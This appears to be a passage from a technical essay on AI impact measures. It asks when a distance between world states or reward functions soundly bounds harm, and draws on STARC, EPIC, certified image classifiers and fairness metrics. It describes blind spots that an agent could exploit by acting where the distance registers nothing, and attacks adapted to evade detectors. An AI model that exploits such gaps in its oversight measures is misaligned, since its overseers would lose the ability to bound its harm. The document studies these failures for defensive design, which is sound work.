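*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses a closely related problem. Developers often learn a reward function from data and need a distance to judge whether it is close enough to the true one. The size of the difference between the two functions is a poor choice. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the function a long way but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. Two functions with tiny rewards can also be very close and yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

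Skalse and colleagues therefore set two tests. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of reward $R_1$ under policy π, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total of $R_2$. Suppose training on $R_2$ moves an agent from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$, where $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all such policies,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

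The left-hand side is the loss under the true reward, and the bracket is the largest possible loss. So a small distance guarantees that the loss is a small fraction of the largest possible loss. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant ℓ such that, for any two reward functions, the loss for some such pair of policies is at least ℓ times the bracket times the distance. A small worst-case loss, as a fraction of the largest possible loss, then guarantees a small distance. A further condition covers rewards under which all policies are equally good.

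Skalse and colleagues' own distances, called STARC metrics, pass both tests. To compute one, a program removes the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking of policies, divides what remains by a measure of its size, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that pass both tests agree up to constant factors. For this reason, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats a STARC metric as the right way to compare reward functions.

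### Why EPIC is not sound

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier distance, EPIC, so that developers could compare two reward functions without training an agent. EPIC first removes potential shaping, a kind of reward term that doesn't affect which policies are best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two functions over a chosen distribution of transitions (a state, an action and a next state). The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which lies between 0 and 1.

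The weakness is that this distribution can include transitions that never happen. Suppose two reward functions for the room both give 1,000 whenever a broken vase becomes whole, which is impossible there. The first also adds 1 for each step in which the record is private, and the second subtracts 1. If all transitions count equally and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.002. But an agent that maximizes the second reward discloses the record at once, which causes the largest possible loss under the first, so U must be at least about 560. Raising the reward for the impossible event to 1,000,000 makes the distance a thousand times smaller and the required U a thousand times larger. Because that reward can be raised without limit, no finite U covers every case.

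Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the loss, and the example is consistent with their proof. Their limit is proportional to the size of the reward function over all transitions in the distribution, so the impossible payment raises it. They include impossible transitions on purpose, because an event that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. Skalse and colleagues reply that a loss should be judged relative to what the agent could have gained or lost in its actual environment. They are surely right for an impact guarantee, since the owner of the room wants protection in that room.

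Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching STARC metric. So EPIC is a fair guide in typical cases, even though it has no worst-case guarantee. A reviewer who tested an outcome distance only on typical cases could miss that kind of flaw. A distance that is sound in theory can also be estimated badly. In a simulated robot arm, sampling estimated the STARC distance between two equivalent reward functions at about 0.9, when the true distance was 0, and between opposite ones at only 1.7.

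### The same tests for world states

For world states, soundness is the harm condition itself. Completeness requires a positive constant k such that

$$|h(s)-h(t)| \ge k\, d_S(s,t),$$

so that states with similar harm are close together. Soundness rules out blind spots, and completeness rules out false alarms. The table applies both tests to five outcome distances in the room, measured from the starting state.

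| Outcome distance | Box moved | Vase broken | Record disclosed | Vase broken and record disclosed | Smallest K | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 if identical, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52 | no |
| Changed features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | no |
| Changed features, without the record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | no |
| Changed features, without the box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100 | yes |

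The same-or-different distance is sound but useless for measuring how much has changed. A designer who tested only for soundness would have no reason to reject it.

Yet a designer shouldn't insist on full completeness. The difference in harm, |h(s) − h(t)|, passes both tests with constants of 1, and any other distance that passes both must agree with it up to constant factors, by the same argument as for reward functions. So a designer with a sound and complete distance would already have a rough measure of harm, which is what nobody could write down. A complete distance must also put equally harmful outcomes at distance 0 from each other, even when the damage is different. With 25 vases in the room, for example, this applies to breaking all of them and disclosing the record, which do the same amount of harm.

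False alarms can push the agent towards harm as well as make it less useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 100 kg of harmless oxygen and another releases 10 kg of poison, a cap of 20 kg forbids the first and permits the second. If harm is proportional to mass for each substance, the distance is sound, with K equal to the harm of a kilogram of the worst poison. But the false alarm about oxygen pushes the agent towards the poison. A reasonable compromise is to require soundness everywhere and few false alarms among the outcomes that the agent's job is likely to involve.

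### Pictures that changed their meaning

The clearest experimental evidence that a correct proof can rest on an unsound distance comes from image classifiers. Researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. In response, they built classifiers with certificates, which are proofs that no change below a certain size alters the label. Keeping the label fixed is desirable only if changes of that size never alter what the picture shows.

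*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The distance between two images was the largest change in any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. One published classifier was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4.

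Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within a distance of 0.4 that turned one digit into another. Their program took an image, searched the dataset for images of other digits, shifted and rotated those slightly, and used the closest one as a guide for altering the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

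| Altered images | People agreed on a new digit | Certified classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, as the proof would lead us to expect. Those labels were wrong because the images now showed something else. The proof is correct, but it covers a distance at which a 3 can become a 5.

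Training for more robustness made this problem worse. For successful alterations of up to 0.3, a classifier without any defence agreed with people 33% of the time, while one trained to withstand changes of that size never did. These percentages are rough because the program succeeded on only 21 of 100 images at this size. Lowering L under a distance that misses some harms might also make the problem worse, because an agent that has to keep the measured distance small has a reason to act in ways the distance doesn't register.

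These experiments used simple digits because no other image task had classifiers that were provably robust to changes of any substantial size. But the distance has the same fault for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size to the original photograph and found that the noise was imperceptible.

They also prove that building a perfect, or *aligned*, distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task, so nobody can expect to have one. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, a program could label any image correctly by finding the nearest example. For impact, an aligned distance would separate all harmful world states from harmless ones. Soundness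 is a weaker requirement, because it permits false alarms and any finite K.

A recent follow-up, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), tests the opposite extreme by making large, obvious changes to a picture while steering the classifier to keep its original label. On small colour photographs, the classifier kept the label every time with almost full confidence. A second classifier, which played no part in making the changes, recognized 48.5% of the altered pictures, compared with about 15% when the changes were random noise of the same size. So pictures at the same distance from their originals can differ greatly in how much of the content survives. These changes are far larger than any certificate covers, and only five people took part in the check against human judgment, so the results extend the earlier ones without repeating them.

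Borji also tested detectors for the altered pictures. Those based on the classifier's confidence caught none of them. One based on the classifier's internal features caught all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it, without lowering the attack's success rate. A designer who repairs an outcome distance should likewise expect that new failures can be found, and search for them after each repair.

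### Asking people for the distance

Fairness researchers have a similar problem. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair algorithm treats similar people similarly, and wrote this as a Lipschitz condition. If a bank approves each loan with some probability, two applicants' probabilities can't differ by more than the distance between the applicants. The condition needs a metric for how similar two people are with regard to loans. If the metric puts people from different postcodes far apart, the bank can satisfy the condition while rejecting applicants because of where they live.

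Later researchers tried to learn such metrics from human judgments, for example by asking which of two people more closely resembles a third. In the fairness condition, underestimating the judged distance is the safe error, because that distance sets the limit and a smaller limit makes the rule stricter. An impact guarantee instead limits the judged distance itself, so the safe error is to overestimate it.

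In the room, a designer could ask the owner whether a broken vase or a disclosed record is the bigger change. Such comparisons give an order but no value for K, and ordering all 28 pairs of states could take about a hundred questions. Asking about gambles gives more information. If the owner would be equally unhappy with a guaranteed broken vase and a 4% chance of disclosure, then disclosure is 25 times as bad as a broken vase. If harms add up, the designer needs only one or two such questions.

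In the experiment with digits, evaluators could see the whole state, and they all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images. But digits are familiar, and harm can be harder to judge. The harm of a disclosed medical record, for example, depends on who reads it and what they do next, which the owner may not be able to foresee. Averaging several people's answers removes careless mistakes but not a mistake they all make.

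A small error in the answers need not ruin the bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers can measure the distance to a stand-in for the true reward and add the stand-in's own error, by the triangle inequality. The same works for harm. If people's estimates are within η of the true harm in every state, and the estimates satisfy the condition with constant K, then

$$|h(s)-h(t)| \le K\,d_S(s,t) + 2\eta.$$

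With η = 1 in the room, the added term equals the harm of one broken vase. The condition is hard to meet "in every state", because a person who has forgotten about the record may be wrong by 50.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people to answer them. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI could treat a high value of an impact measure as a sign that the designer should give feedback. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it can't find harmful acts that the distance misses, because those never produce a high value. To find them, people have to look at pairs of states that the distance puts close together.

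Gleave and colleagues also suggest that several learned reward functions are more likely to be correct when they are close to one another. Such agreement is weak evidence against a blind spot. If developers train ten models on descriptions of the room that leave out the record, the models will probably agree, and all ten will fail to register the disclosure.

### Searching for close pairs

A designer can start with a short list of pairs that must be far apart, with a minimum distance for each. Suppose the owner wants one unit of outcome distance to stand for about one broken vase, or 2 units of harm. The starting state and the state after disclosure must then be at least 25 apart. Under the distance that counts only the vase and the box, they are 0 apart, so that distance fails the check.

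The list covers only harms that someone thought of, so the designer next searches for pairs of states that are close under the distance but that people judge very different. In the room, the designer can examine all four pairs at distance 0. The two states in each pair have the same vase and box but different records, and the owner would object to all four pairs.

In a larger world, the designer has to choose the pairs with care. Suppose a hundred independent yes-or-no features describe the state and the distance leaves out one of them. Two states picked at random almost never agree on the other 99, so random comparisons would almost never reveal the omission. Changing one feature at a time reveals it in at most a hundred comparisons. The designer can also search in the other direction, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, by starting from a state that people judge to be terrible and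 changing whatever people don't mind changing until the distance from the baseline is as small as possible. People should take part in this search, since the digits altered by hand succeeded more than twice as often as those altered by the program.

None of this works if the model of the world leaves out the record. The room then has four states, and no two of them differ in whether a stranger has read the owner's papers. The designer can find this gap only by asking about the real room. It helps to ask the owner to name the worst thing that could happen there without changing any entry in the description.

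### Combining distances in the room

Once the search has found a blind spot, the designer can build a second distance that covers it and take the larger of the two for each pair of states. The maximum of several metrics or pseudometrics obeys the triangle inequality, because each of them obeys it and none exceeds the maximum. If any one of the distances is sound for a harm, the maximum is sound for it too, with the same K or a smaller one. If total harm is a sum of parts, each covered by a different distance, the K for the maximum is at most the sum of the constants for the parts.

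Taking the maximum of several distances raises L to the largest of their separate constants, so a single sensitive distance can determine L for the whole set. The designer must recompute L after adding each distance.

Like any measure based on the largest change, the maximum does not add up damage across distances. A single distance should therefore add up the damage to all the vases, and the maximum should combine that distance with those for other kinds of harm.

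In the room, the second distance is 0 if the record has the same status in both states, and a fixed number otherwise. The table shows the repair with that number set to 1 and to 25. In the last row, the designer also counts sending anything as 25 units of action instead of 0.1, the effort it takes.

| Outcome distance | Action distance | L | K | Limit on extra harm at an action distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
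| Vase and box only | effort | 1 | none | none |
| Maximum with record at 1 | effort | 10 | 52 | 520 |
| Maximum with record at 25 | effort | 250 | 2.08 | 520 |
| Maximum with record at 25 | effort, but sending counts as 25 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Once the distance includes the record, it registers the harm from disclosure and K is finite, but L rises from 1 to 10. The limit on extra harm is then 520, which is trivial because the worst possible harm in the room is 52. As with the weighted feature distances, giving the record more weight doesn't improve the limit. An agent limited to an effort of 1 can disclose the record, so the room was never safe at that effort, although the distance without the record didn't show this.

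Only the change to the action distance gives a useful limit. An agent with a budget of 1 can then move the box or, at worst, break the vase, and the limit of 2.08 is close to the true maximum of 2. The designer got the figure of 25 from the owner's answer about the 4% gamble, which is a fact about what the owner values, though much less than a full account of harm. If the owner also wants the agent to send the record to a doctor, a budget of 1 forbids that too. To allow it, the designer would have to include in the state who has received the record, and use a smaller distance for the doctor than for a stranger on both sides of the inequality.
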